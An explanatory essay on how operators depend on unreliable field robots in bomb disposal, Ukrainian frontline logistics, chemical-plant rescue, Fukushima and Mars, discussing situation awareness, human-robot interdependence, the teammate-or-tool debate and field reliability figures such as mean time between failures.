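# How human operators come to depend on unreliable robot teammates, and what designers owe them

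## Robots, operators and missions

Armies, fire brigades, space agencies and the owners of damaged nuclear plants send robots into places where people cannot safely go. An operator directs or supervises the robot from a distance and has to deal with any problems it runs into. Researchers call the machine a robot teammate when it does part of a shared task with people, but the term doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind. The operator relies on the robot to see, reach and carry things, and the robot often can't get out of trouble without the operator.

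Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, operated a Talon, a small tracked robot with four cameras, every day of a deployment to Afghanistan in 2013. In *Networked for War*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rivero (2026) recalls a mission on which he spent nearly forty minutes inching the robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb with a pressure plate. None of the cameras gave him a clear view down onto the ground just ahead of the tracks. Every few metres he stopped, switched between feeds and tried to build a three-dimensional picture from four grainy images. Meanwhile, the rest of his team and the troops guarding it sat exposed. Their only way to see more was to raise a camera mast on their armoured vehicle.

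The radio link between operator and robot also failed regularly throughout the deployment, especially when a building or a ditch came between them. Rivero names this as the most common reason his team's missions failed. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, which the team had brought the robot to avoid.

Both problems persist. Ukrainian crews now control ground robots by satellite, radio, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays, but according to Rivero they still struggle to keep a reliable link under Russian jamming. Their satellite terminals often carry as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor.

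### Degrees of autonomy

Rivero drove the Talon by teleoperation. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its 2008 vocabulary, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*. A teleoperator works from somewhere off the robot, relies on feedback from its sensors, and either controls its motors directly or keeps setting it small goals one after another. Steering a robot while watching it with your own eyes is easier, and NIST calls that remote control. A teleoperator can't see the robot directly, so what they know of its surroundings depends entirely on what it sends back, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remote driving over rough ground.

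Under supervised autonomy, the robot finds its own way for long stretches while the operator watches and steps in when something looks wrong. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with differing amounts of expertise supervised robots this way in a simulator. The simulator ran the autonomy software and mission maps that a team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had used in an underground robotics contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Participants intervened by placing waypoints, spots on the map for the robot to head for. The researchers concluded that in such a system the operator must be able to step in unprompted and the robot must be able to request help.

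NIST defines full autonomy as a robot completing its assigned mission without human intervention, adapting to conditions as it goes, "within a defined scope". On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres along the rim of a Martian crater in two and a half hours without anyone steering it. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes more than twelve minutes to arrive, which makes steering from Earth impossible. The drive was fully autonomous, but the mission as a whole was not, because it relied on work done on Earth beforehand. An AI model, Claude, had chosen the waypoints, a job that human planners normally do, and engineers had run the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables before sending them. Between waypoints,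 the rover steers around obstacles using its own navigation software, which works only from the rover's viewpoint and cannot plan very far ahead, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

Control of a robot ranges from direct driving to supervision, and Feng and colleagues place several kinds of shared control in between. They note that real systems mix them, shifting authority between the operator and the robot as the terrain gets harder or the operator gets busier. The usual name for a position on this scale is the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does without human input.

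A robot's level of autonomy depends on more than its technical skill. Distance can raise it. *Space AI* (2025) describes how communication delay in deep-space work pushes operators away from low-level commands and towards setting goals and constraints. Ethical concerns can also limit autonomy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials insist on keeping a human in any decision to fire, because civilians still live in the contested areas.

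### What a mission adds

A factory robot works on a flat floor, among parts whose shape and position an engineer fixed in advance. It has mains power and a wired network, and if it jams, a technician can stop it and walk over to look. Robots on missions lack most of these advantages, and which ones they lack depends on the kind of mission.

Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The response team kept people about 200 metres away and sent in a tracked robot to open a valve so that an inert gas could flow into the reactor. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from the Field* that the team had a box of better sensors for the robot, including a laser scanner and thermal cameras, but left it behind. The box needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up over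 that distance in the time available, and it had no protection against the corrosive air and the water inside the building. The operators therefore had only three camera views to work with in a dark building full of debris. The crew planned to use a drone for a second angle on the valve, but called off the flight because its radio signal could not penetrate the building well enough.

The robot took about ten minutes to reach the valve, although the distance was short. A member of the plant's crisis team had to pick out the right reactor in the camera images and help decide which valve to turn. The operators opened it with a loop of metal rope on an arm extension that the company's locksmith shop had made for the job. They had rehearsed on a similar valve and found that the robot might tip over without the extension. No one was trying to stop these operators, but they were short of camera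 angles, as the operators of another tracked robot had been at Rivero's ravine eleven years earlier.

Ground robots are harder to operate when an enemy is attacking them. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions between January and 20 August 2026. In the one brigade for which she gives a breakdown, about 19 in 20 tasks were supply runs or evacuations. Mines, drones, gunfire, broken communications and bad ground often destroy the robots. In March 2026, near the city of Pokrovsk, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle and sent a robot to fetch a casualty. It covered about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. A drone hit it and it briefly lost its link, but the wounded soldier survived. Driving over such ground takes a feel for terrain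 that flying a drone does not teach, and Small Wars Journal reports that training operators is harder than it looks.

Nuclear work is slow by comparison, and the robots don't come under fire. At Fukushima, the Japanese plant where reactors melted down in 2011, the difficulties are radiation and ignorance of what lies inside. An April 2026 diagram of Unit 2 by TEPCO (2026), the utility that owns the plant, shows dose rates reaching 15 to 70 grays an hour. Four or five grays to the whole body can kill a person, so even at the lower rate someone could receive a fatal dose within twenty minutes.

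TEPCO's staff therefore work a long robotic arm from a remote operations centre, as TEPCO (2026) set out in July. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm went in on 2 October for an investigation of about half a year, and that the operators must use water jets to cut away rails and cables that could block its path. Two earlier rounds of sampling retrieved about 0.9 grams of melted fuel debris in total. The equipment fails here too. Cameras broke down during a trial retrieval at the same reactor, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station status of the investigation into camera malfunctions* (2026).

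| Setting | What the person cannot do there | What the robot cannot do there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military: evacuation in Ukraine | Cross mined ground under enemy drones without grave risk | Count on surviving the trip or keeping its link | Bidochko |
| Rescue: German chemical plant | Go near a reactor that may explode | Pick out the right reactor and valve, or show the valve from a second angle | Lichtenfeld and colleagues |
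| Space: Perseverance on Mars | Be there at all, or steer live from Earth | Plan a long route from its own viewpoint | JPL; Anthropic |
| Nuclear: Fukushima Unit 2 | Stay near the melted fuel for more than minutes | Get far inside before its operators clear a path | TEPCO; Jiji Press |

### Reliability and situation awareness

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a robot performs a stated function for a stated time under stated conditions. A Talon is more reliable on an open road, in sight of its operator, than behind a building that blocks its radio signal, because the radio is part of the system. A single reliability figure for the Talon would mean little without the function, time and conditions it applies to. Rivero gives no figure and says only that the link failed regularly.

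In the ravine, so far as his account goes, nothing failed. The tracks turned and the cameras sent their pictures for forty minutes. Rivero was short of something else, situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The three parts come from a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls the most widely adopted framework for the subject. Applied to a robot on its way down a ravine, they look like this:

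- **Perception** is picking up the relevant facts: there is a rut in front of the left track, and the suspected pressure plate is a little way beyond it.
- **Comprehension** is putting those facts together. The robot is already leaning, and the rut will make it lean further.
- **Projection** is seeing what follows. Another metre straight ahead and the robot may roll over, perhaps onto the plate.

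Each level depends on the ones below it. An operator who never sees the rut cannot foresee the roll, however good their judgement. Rivero's routine of stopping and switching feeds was a slow, manual way to reach the first two levels, and it kept his team in the open longer.

Awareness here means the operator's awareness. Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, distinguish it from the robot's information processing and count only the information the robot passes on as its contribution. A robot could therefore have an excellent map of the ravine in its memory while its operator knows nothing about the terrain. A broken link also deprives the operator of information, but abruptly, since the pictures stop just when the operator most needs to know what has happened.

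### From dependence to a duty

Much of the reasoning that leads from cases like these to a demand on designers is already in Schuster and Jentsch's paper. They wrote it when operators still drove most ground robots by hand, as Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2012), in *The importance of shared mental models and shared situation awareness*, observed at the time, and they were looking ahead to more autonomous machines. Such robots, they argued, may go on facing uncertainty in what they sense and decide. Operators can make up for it if they stay aware of the mission. But experience with aircraft and other automated systems shows how hard that is, and when automation fails, people often turn out to have lost track. With the operator's lack of alternatives added, and a conclusion about obligation, the argument has six steps:

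1. Robots in complex environments will fail some of the time.
2. People use them there because they lack a good alternative.
3. Robots that fail need people to recover them.
4. Recovery requires situation awareness.
5. Working with robots can erode situation awareness.
6. So those who design and field robots must preserve it.

Few people would dispute that robots fail, so the important questions are how often they fail and at which tasks. The claim that operators lack alternatives needs more care. Rivero's team had one, because the leader could walk to the bomb and sometimes did. That alternative was terrible, which is enough for the argument, but its existence shows that dependence comes in degrees.

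The claim that robots need people to recover them is easier to dispute, because an army with enough cheap robots can send another. NIST's vocabulary does make recovery part of the operator's job. When something goes wrong, the operator works out what problem the robot is having with the physical world, solves it if possible, and otherwise passes the robot to a mechanic. But Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Ukrainians lost six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back. Rivero himself wants robots cheap enough to lose. Sending another works when the lost robot is empty, but much less well when it has a casualty on board or is an arm stuck inside a reactor.

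"Erode" covers two different problems. In the ravine, Rivero never had a good picture of the situation because the cameras could not give him one. An operator who supervises a capable robot may start with a good picture and lose it while the robot works alone. Schuster and Jentsch meant the second problem. They expected it to be worst when the robot is highly autonomous and the task gives the human and the robot little reason to exchange information, but they offered this as a proposition for others to test.

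Schuster and Jentsch recommend designing for awareness because it should make the team perform better, and they don't discuss what anyone owes the operator. The last step, from the five factual claims to a "must", also needs a moral premise, perhaps that whoever makes a person dependent on a machine owes that person the means to cope when it fails. A manufacturer could accept all five claims, and even that premise, and still reply that the duty falls on the army, which chose to send the robot into the ravine.

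## What it means for people and robots to depend on each other

Rivero's bomb-disposal team and NASA's Mars rover crew both depended on a robot, but only the bomb-disposal team could send a person instead. When the Talon's radio link failed, the team leader could still walk to the bomb, although using the robot was the better way to do the job. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops a vocabulary for such differences. It is written for engineers who want robots to work jointly with people instead of merely taking orders or running alone.

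### Capacity and dependence

The first term is capacity, which covers everything inherent in a person or machine, such as knowledge, skills and resources, that it needs "to competently perform an activity individually". For example, a robot that fetches a can of soda has to plan a route to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the right can. It also needs the soda's location in its memory and enough battery charge, so a robot with all the skills but a nearly flat battery lacks the capacity for the job.

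Dependence exists when someone or something "lacks a required capacity to competently perform an activity in a given context", and independence means having that capacity. Context matters because an operator who can easily drive a Talon across an open yard may be unable to drive it down a ravine using four grainy camera feeds.

How the activity is described matters just as much. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) had already made this point about autonomy. Some driverless cars in a DARPA contest could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road, but only partly autonomous if the task is to finish the course.

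People and robots must meet the hard dependencies in an activity to carry it out at all, while meeting the soft ones only makes it go better. Soft support includes warning a teammate to watch their step, telling them you're running late or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest, from their own observations, that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

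"Soft" is a misleading word for some of these cases. Rivero's team could disarm a bomb by hand, so its dependence on the Talon was soft, but with the robot nobody had to stand over the bomb. If the task is defined as disarming the bomb without anyone going near it, the dependence is hard. An argument about what designers owe operators therefore has to consider what the person would have to do without the robot, not just whether the dependence is labeled soft or hard.

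### Why mutual dependence is not enough

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as "the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on" to manage the hard or soft dependencies in something they do together. They find the common usage, in which interdependence often just means that each party needs the other, too simple.

On this definition, mutual dependence means that the person and the robot each lack something the other has, while interdependence is the arrangement, built by designers, that makes up for what they lack. If the radio link to a robot behind a building fails, the two are still mutually dependent, because the robot needs its operator more than ever and the operator still needs its cameras and gripper. But they are no longer interdependent, because neither can do anything for the other.

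People and robots can also depend on each other when neither lacks an ability it needs. A robot that can cross a field unaided may still do better if its operator tells it that the far gate is shut. Rules can make a robot depend on a person too. A robot might be able to aim and fire a gun by itself, but Ukrainian officials insist that a human take part in the decision, so the robot has to wait for one.

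The definitions don't quite fit soft support. If dependence means lacking a required capacity, and soft interdependence doesn't come from any such lack, then a soft dependency is not strictly a dependence. It is easier to understand as an opportunity for one party to help the other.

The contributions also have to fit together. Johnson and colleagues compare them to those of a railway engine and a cargo car. The engine supplies the power, the car holds the cargo, and the coupling has to fit both and bear the load. The two are interdependent only because they share the job of moving cargo, since the engine could otherwise run without the car.

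### From the guide dog to the scout robot

Making up for one dependence often creates another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's blindness by leading, but the person then has to control where the dog leads. That second need exists only because the person relies on a guide.

A scout robot in a partly collapsed building sets off a longer chain:

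1. The person can't go in, because the floor may give way, so the robot goes.
2. The robot's software can't tell whether a dark patch ahead is a puddle or a hole, so the robot needs the person's judgement.
3. The person can't see the patch directly, so that judgement depends on the robot's camera and radio.

Some robots have long asked for this kind of help. Fong's 2001 thesis, which Johnson and colleagues build on, described a robot that asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?"

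The scout's operator is worse off than the blind person in one respect. The blind person controls the guide dog by voice and harness, which don't depend on the dog's eyes. The operator has to look through the robot's own camera, so if the camera breaks, the operator can't make up for the robot's lost vision.

This is true only of some failures. If a robot's track jams but its camera still works, the operator can see what the robot is caught on and try reversing. The operator can't diagnose and fix the problem this way when the fault is in the robot's sensors, communications or power supply.

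There are ways to reduce this dependence, but they have drawbacks. A second robot could provide a separate view, but it would need its own reliable link, which the crew at the German chemical plant could not get for their drone. Fong's robot made the decision itself if the operator did not answer in time. That keeps a robot moving when its link is dead, but the robot must then answer a question it needed help with, and this approach is little use if the camera is broken. Rivero's team sent a person instead.

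Better software removes some dependencies. A robot that can reliably tell a puddle from a hole no longer needs a person to do it. But as Johnson and colleagues pointed out in 2011, automating part of a task also changes what people and machines need from each other. In one of their examples, a computer selects an action and a person approves it. The person then depends on the computer for its reasoning and level of confidence, which nobody needed when the person made the choice.

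### How the work passes between them

In 1967, the organisational theorist James Thompson divided interdependence into three types according to how work passes between the parties. Researchers have since applied these types to people and machines.

In pooled interdependence, each party does a complete piece of work, and the overall result is the sum of those pieces. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives the example of workers in a call centre. Another example is four supply robots, each driving to a different position. If one hits a mine, its load is lost, but the other three still arrive.

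In sequential interdependence, each party needs the output of the one before, as on an assembly line. Perseverance's AI-planned drive worked this way. The rover could not start until the engineers had checked and sent the commands, and any mistake they missed would have reached the rover.

In reciprocal interdependence, each side needs what the other produces. Rivero and the robot depended on each other this way during the descent into the ravine. The robot sent pictures, he sent a command, and after the robot moved, he needed new pictures. If either side stops, the other soon has to stop too.

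Schuster and Jentsch use "reciprocal" somewhat differently, for work in which each party has a special role but the steps can come in any order, as in a surgical team. In their example, a person and a robot keeping watch do pooled work if they watch separate buildings, but reciprocal work if they watch separate rooms in one building, because the people the robot monitors may affect the people the human monitors. Schuster and Jentsch add that a person and a robot can depend on each other for information even when their physical work is separate. This matters for dangerous missions, where the robot goes so that the person can stay away.

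Johnson and colleagues consider Thompson's types relevant but too coarse for people and machines working closely on one task. The types describe the planned flow of work, so they can miss help that nobody planned. For example, the operator of one supply robot might warn another operator that a bridge is down, even though their deliveries are pooled. The types also don't cover whether a person could manage without the robot.

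That omission matters when applying laboratory results to the field. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 studies from 53 papers and found no pooled teams. In the largest group, 18 studies, an AI assisted a person who could technically have done the whole task alone. In another six studies, the person and the AI had to work together, typically because neither could perform every action or because one had information the other lacked. Much of this evidence therefore concerns soft dependence, whereas the operators at Fukushima face the hard kind. Most of the experiments also took place in simulations, other laboratory set-ups or commercial video games.

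### Four hard cases

A wounded soldier lying on a robot that somebody else is driving, as in the evacuation near Pokrovsk, lacks the capacity to get himself out, so his dependence is hard. But like the cargo in the train example, rather than the cargo car, he is not interdependent, because once he is aboard, neither the robot nor its operator needs anything from him.

An argument that starts from mutual dependence therefore overlooks the person with the most to lose. If one-way dependence is enough to create a duty, his claim is stronger than the operator's, and the operator's awareness matters largely because this person's life depends on it. Designers could also give him a part in the work. He may be able to see the ground directly, and with a radio or a stop button he could warn the operator that the robot is about to tip over.

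An operator who loses the skill to do a task by hand becomes dependent on the robot, even if the robot and the task haven't changed, because skills are part of capacity. For example, a bomb-disposal technician who has sent a robot every time for years may still consider approaching the bomb in person a fallback, despite having lost the skills to do it. The definitions can account for this if someone reassesses the operator's capacity from time to time. An analysis done only once, when the robot was new, would still class the dependence as soft.

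Lost skill also differs from the new need to control the dog in the guide-dog example. That need ends when the person stops using the dog, but an operator who stops using the robot does not immediately regain the skill.

A spare robot makes each robot replaceable, but by the 2014 definition it doesn't end the operator's dependence on the first one. That definition treats dependence as a lack in the operator, who still can't enter the building however many robots are parked outside.

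An operator with a spare robot may not need to recover the first one, but still needs to know why it stopped. Whatever stopped it may also stop the spare, especially if it was jamming or a minefield.

The last case is an operator who distrusts a robot but has to use it. Trust is an attitude, and dependence is a lack of capacity, so distrusting the robot doesn't make the operator less dependent on it. Distrust may, however, change the operator's reliance, meaning what they leave to the robot. They might send it in because there is no other way to see inside, but disregard its warnings and check every reading. Soft interdependence would probably decline first because it is optional, leaving only the exchanges the task requires.

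*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) calls a team in which the human doesn't trust the machine a "pseudo" team, and one in which the robot shares too little information a "blind" team. An operator who distrusts a scout robot may be in both at once. The term "pseudo" implies that a real team requires trust, but an operator can depend on a robot without trusting it, and can be stranded just as badly as one who does trust it.

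### Teammate or tool

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what would make a machine a teammate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) proposed a demanding standard. People who act jointly make what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to coordinate, work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns. They must also be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

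The compact requires anyone who intends to drop out to signal it, but a robot whose radio dies behind a wall drops out without warning. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter into the rich compacts that people make with each other. They thought machines might eventually become team members in the way a young child or a novice can.

In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, Groom (2008) doubted that designers should aim to make robots teammates, as she had in a 2007 paper with Clifford Nass. From research on human teams, she listed what teammates must do: share a goal and a mental model of the work, put the group's needs before their own, know their roles and trust each other. People need to converse with their teammates to check any of this, and she wrote that no robot had come close to full conversation. She also pointed out that a robot may drive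 into a burning building and destroy itself, which human teammates are likely to experience as a betrayal. In her view, robots already worked well as tools and as machines that complete a set task.

Groom's point about conversation has dated. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) lists chatbots built on large language models among the usual "teammates" in recent experiments, alongside video-game bots and humans secretly posing as the AI. But Groom wanted conversation because it lets people confirm that they share a goal, and an operator can't be sure of that from fluent talk alone.

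The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling robots "teammates". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes his plea for designers to speak of "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices" instead. According to the review, he argues that the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility and leads designers to imitate human sociability, while the idea of a "supertool" directs them towards control and predictable results. In his slides for a talk, *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman says that only humans are legally and morally liable.

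He also cites the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* quotes her as worrying that the metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do distinctively well. On that view, a scout robot needs a thermal camera more than a friendly voice.

But changing the word won't stop people from responding to robots socially. Groom classes robot vacuum cleaners and soldiers' robots as tools or task completers, yet she cites a study in which half the families with a robot vacuum cleaner developed a social relationship with it. She also cites anecdotes of soldiers who named their robots and grieved when the robots were damaged.

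The two camps also ask for much the same design. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, wanted machines designed from the start to let users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and redirect it when they need to. A crane driver would want the same from a crane, and Shneiderman's supertools would have to provide it. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick".

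Hughes and Habli show that what counts as a human-AI team depends heavily on how "teammate" is defined. If a teammate must be more than a tool and have capabilities that its partners lack, 25 of their 54 studies of human-AI teams would no longer qualify. They also note that, on a generous reading of the term, even a vehicle or a calculator could be called interdependent with its user. The engine and the cargo car are interdependent too, and nobody would call either a teammate. So interdependence does not make a robot a teammate, and an argument based on interdependence can hold even if the robot isn't one.

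The factual steps of that argument hold whether the scout is called a teammate or a tool. When its camera fails, its operator loses the view either way. The choice of word matters more to the conclusion about duty. Calling the relationship a compact suggests that the robot owes its operator something, such as notice that it is about to fail. But nobody can hold a robot to an agreement, so any duty to give that notice must fall on the people who design the robot or send it out. Shneiderman reaches the same conclusion directly by making only humans liable. Any claim that the robot itself owes or is owed something would need a separate defence, but the operator's claim does not depend on it.

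A practical disagreement remains over whether the robot should alert the operator to trouble or the operator should check for it. Klein and colleagues want a machine to signal when it is having trouble, before it fails. A tool can have a gauge that shows the same thing, but the gauge helps only if someone looks at it. An operator who thinks of the robot as a teammate may wait for it to report trouble, even if its designers gave it only a gauge and no way to alert anyone.

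## How reliable robots are in the field

The argument that designers have duties to operators who depend on robots starts from the premise that robots in complex environments sometimes fail. But a robot can be called "unreliable" because it breaks down, it loses its radio link, its software makes a bad decision or an enemy blows it up, and the operator's position is different in each case.

### Four ways to fail

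| What happens | What the operator can see | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine breaks | Usually the live picture, unless the fault is in the cameras or power supply | Use whatever still works, or send someone to repair it |
| The link drops | Only the last picture and the last known position | Move an antenna or relay, or wait for the signal to return |
| The autonomy misjudges | Everything the robot normally sends, often with no sign of a fault | Take over, if they notice in time |
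| The enemy destroys the robot | Nothing from the robot, though perhaps the wreck from a drone overhead | Send another robot or a person, or give up |

An operator can't tell from a frozen picture whether a robot has lost its link or been destroyed. A robot that lost its signal behind a row of trees may reconnect if someone moves the relay, but waiting for a destroyed robot wastes time that a casualty may not have. A link can also weaken without dropping, so that the operator can still send commands but the video is too poor to steer by.

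A bad decision by the software is harder to notice because it can happen when nothing is broken. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, count it as a software failure when a robot runs its code exactly as written and still gets a poor result. Rare errors also add up over a long task. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (2024), which reports tests of a robot in a grocery store, gives the example of a robot that gets each action right 99% of the time and takes ten actions a minute. It has a 0.2% chance of getting through an hour without an error. To have a 95% chance, it could make only about one error in 12,000 actions.

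Engineers usually treat survivability, the ability to withstand attack, separately from reliability. A robot that never breaks down may still last only a few missions if it comes under attack. The definition of reliability allows the two to be treated separately or together, since its "stated conditions" may or may not include mines and drones.

Operator error can also cause a working robot to fail. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, classified human failures alongside physical ones. Slips, in which someone has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, were more common than mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong.

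### Measuring breakdowns

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next. A robot that fails five times in 40 hours of operation has an MTBF of 8 hours.

Availability is the share of time a robot is in working order. Engineers usually calculate it by dividing the mean time between failures (MTBF) by the sum of the MTBF and the average time out of action. With an MTBF of 8 hours, a robot that takes an hour to fix is available 89% of the time. If it has to wait two days for a part after each failure, its availability falls to 14%. An operator mid-mission cares mostly about the MTBF, while a commander planning next week's missions also needs to know the availability.

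Carlson and Murphy, of the University of South Florida, analysed two years of failures in 13 robots of seven models, which worked in a variety of environments (*Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, 2003). The robots averaged 8 hours between failures (MTBF), and their availability was below 50%. Among the robots built for field work, the platform itself caused 42% of the failures.

A year later, in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) extended the records to 15 robots over three years. The mean time between failures had tripled to 24 hours, but the robots were still available only 54% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a robot was out of action for about 20 hours after each failure.

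The often-cited range of 6 to 20 hours between failures comes from a wider survey, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005). It combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), the military term for a ground robot. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. One of those tests, from 1997, had 35 failures in 32 days.

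The main cause of failure varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move around or handle things. In another, 54% were in the control system. Common problems included short radio range and too little bandwidth for video, so the failures classed as physical were partly communication failures.

Carlson's thesis shows that part of the spread from 6 to 20 hours comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure. It also reports that in one study, 94% of failures suspended the robot's task until someone had repaired it. In two others, two-thirds of failures could be repaired in the field. A field repair usually requires someone to reach the robot, which for Rivero's team would have meant walking down the ravine towards the bomb.

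### The odds of finishing a twelve-hour mission

An MTBF can be turned into the odds of finishing a mission if the failure rate is constant, meaning that a robot is no more likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first. The probability of running for a time *t* without a failure is then:

P(no failure) = e^(−t / MTBF)

For a mission of 12 hours, about as long as the evacuation near Pokrovsk took, the odds are:

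| MTBF | Chance of 12 hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 14% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 20 hours | 55% |
| 24 hours | 61% |
| 114 hours | 90% |
| 234 hours | 95% |

A robot with an MTBF of 8 hours therefore has only a 37% chance of running for 8 hours without a failure. Its MTBF must be many times longer than the mission before its operator can reasonably expect it to finish without a failure.

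Real failure rates are rarely constant. New machines often fail because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because of wear. Some faults also build up during a run. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in an inspection robot's positioning software that a short trial would probably have missed, because it appeared only after long periods of operation, when heat had built up and slowed the processor.

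Failures also tend to come in clusters. Staniaszek and colleagues saw this in their own records and thought the likely reason was that one bad setting or faulty part caused repeated failures. Suppose a robot has an MTBF of 8 hours, but its failures come in quick bursts of four, so that the bursts are 32 hours apart on average. If no burst is under way when a 12-hour mission starts, the robot has a 69% chance of finishing without a failure, compared with 22% if failures came at a constant rate. Once a burst has begun, though, the operator should expect another failure very soon.

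The failure rate also depends on operating conditions, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended the standard calculation to account for them. This helps with heat or rough ground if someone has measured their effects, but less with a radio link that fails every time the robot drives behind a particular building. An enemy who has watched a robot take the same road twice will probably be waiting the third time, and the calculation doesn't apply there because the risk depends on what the robot did before.

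Carlson and her colleagues did not consider their average times between failures reliable predictors of future failures, because the individual times varied so widely. The 22% and 55% figures are best read as illustrations of how quickly modest failure rates add up over a long mission, not as forecasts for any particular robot.

### Newer robots in calmer places

Robots have since run for much longer indoors. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes a service robot that kept going for 28 days in 2015, until its motors stopped responding to commands. A firmware update later fixed the fault.

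Staniaszek and colleagues tested a four-legged Spot robot at a British robotics test facility in 2023 and in the hall of the JET fusion reactor in 2024. Excluding minor interventions, the mean time between interventions was 78 hours over 49 days at the test facility and 140 hours over 35 days at JET.

The total time included periods when the robot was charging. It spent only 13 hours on missions at the test facility and 19.5 at JET, which works out to one intervention per hour of mission time at the first site and one every three and a quarter hours at the second. These rates overstate how often the robot failed on missions, because some faults arose at other times. At JET, five of the six interventions were full restarts, which the team traced to a program that sometimes shut the software down when operators reconnected to the system. Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlson and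 Murphy's.

The most useful recent evidence comes from underwater. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 dives by Sentry, a robot that explores the deep sea for scientists, mostly by itself. The records cover about 5,400 hours, so the average dive lasted about 12 hours:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
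| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

If any departure from the plan counts as a failure, Sentry looks about as reliable as the ground robots of twenty years ago. Its 57% chance of a trouble-free 12-hour dive corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 21 hours, assuming a constant failure rate. If only an aborted dive counts, Sentry had one failure every 225 hours over the same dives.

Some of the departures had little to do with the robot and resulted from things like bad weather or a change in the scientists' schedule. The researchers used two AI language models to sort the written dive reports, and had to settle 123 of 387 classifications themselves because the models disagreed. The number of aborted dives is therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown of causes. Even so, the results suggest that robots can fail often and still succeed in their missions if something or someone corrects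 the problem. On Sentry, the robot's own software or its operators often did so.

### What Ukraine's figures can and cannot show

Unlike Sentry, Ukraine's ground robots face an enemy, and they work on a far larger scale. The Defence Ministry counted 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that the total for October passed 30,000.

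Through May, this growth came from more units adopting robots, so it doesn't show that the robots became more reliable. According to Bidochko's article in War on the Rocks, the number of military units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059 over the same months, so the average unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May.

The totals may also leave out robots that set out and never arrived. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* describes the ministry's figure as a count of completed missions.

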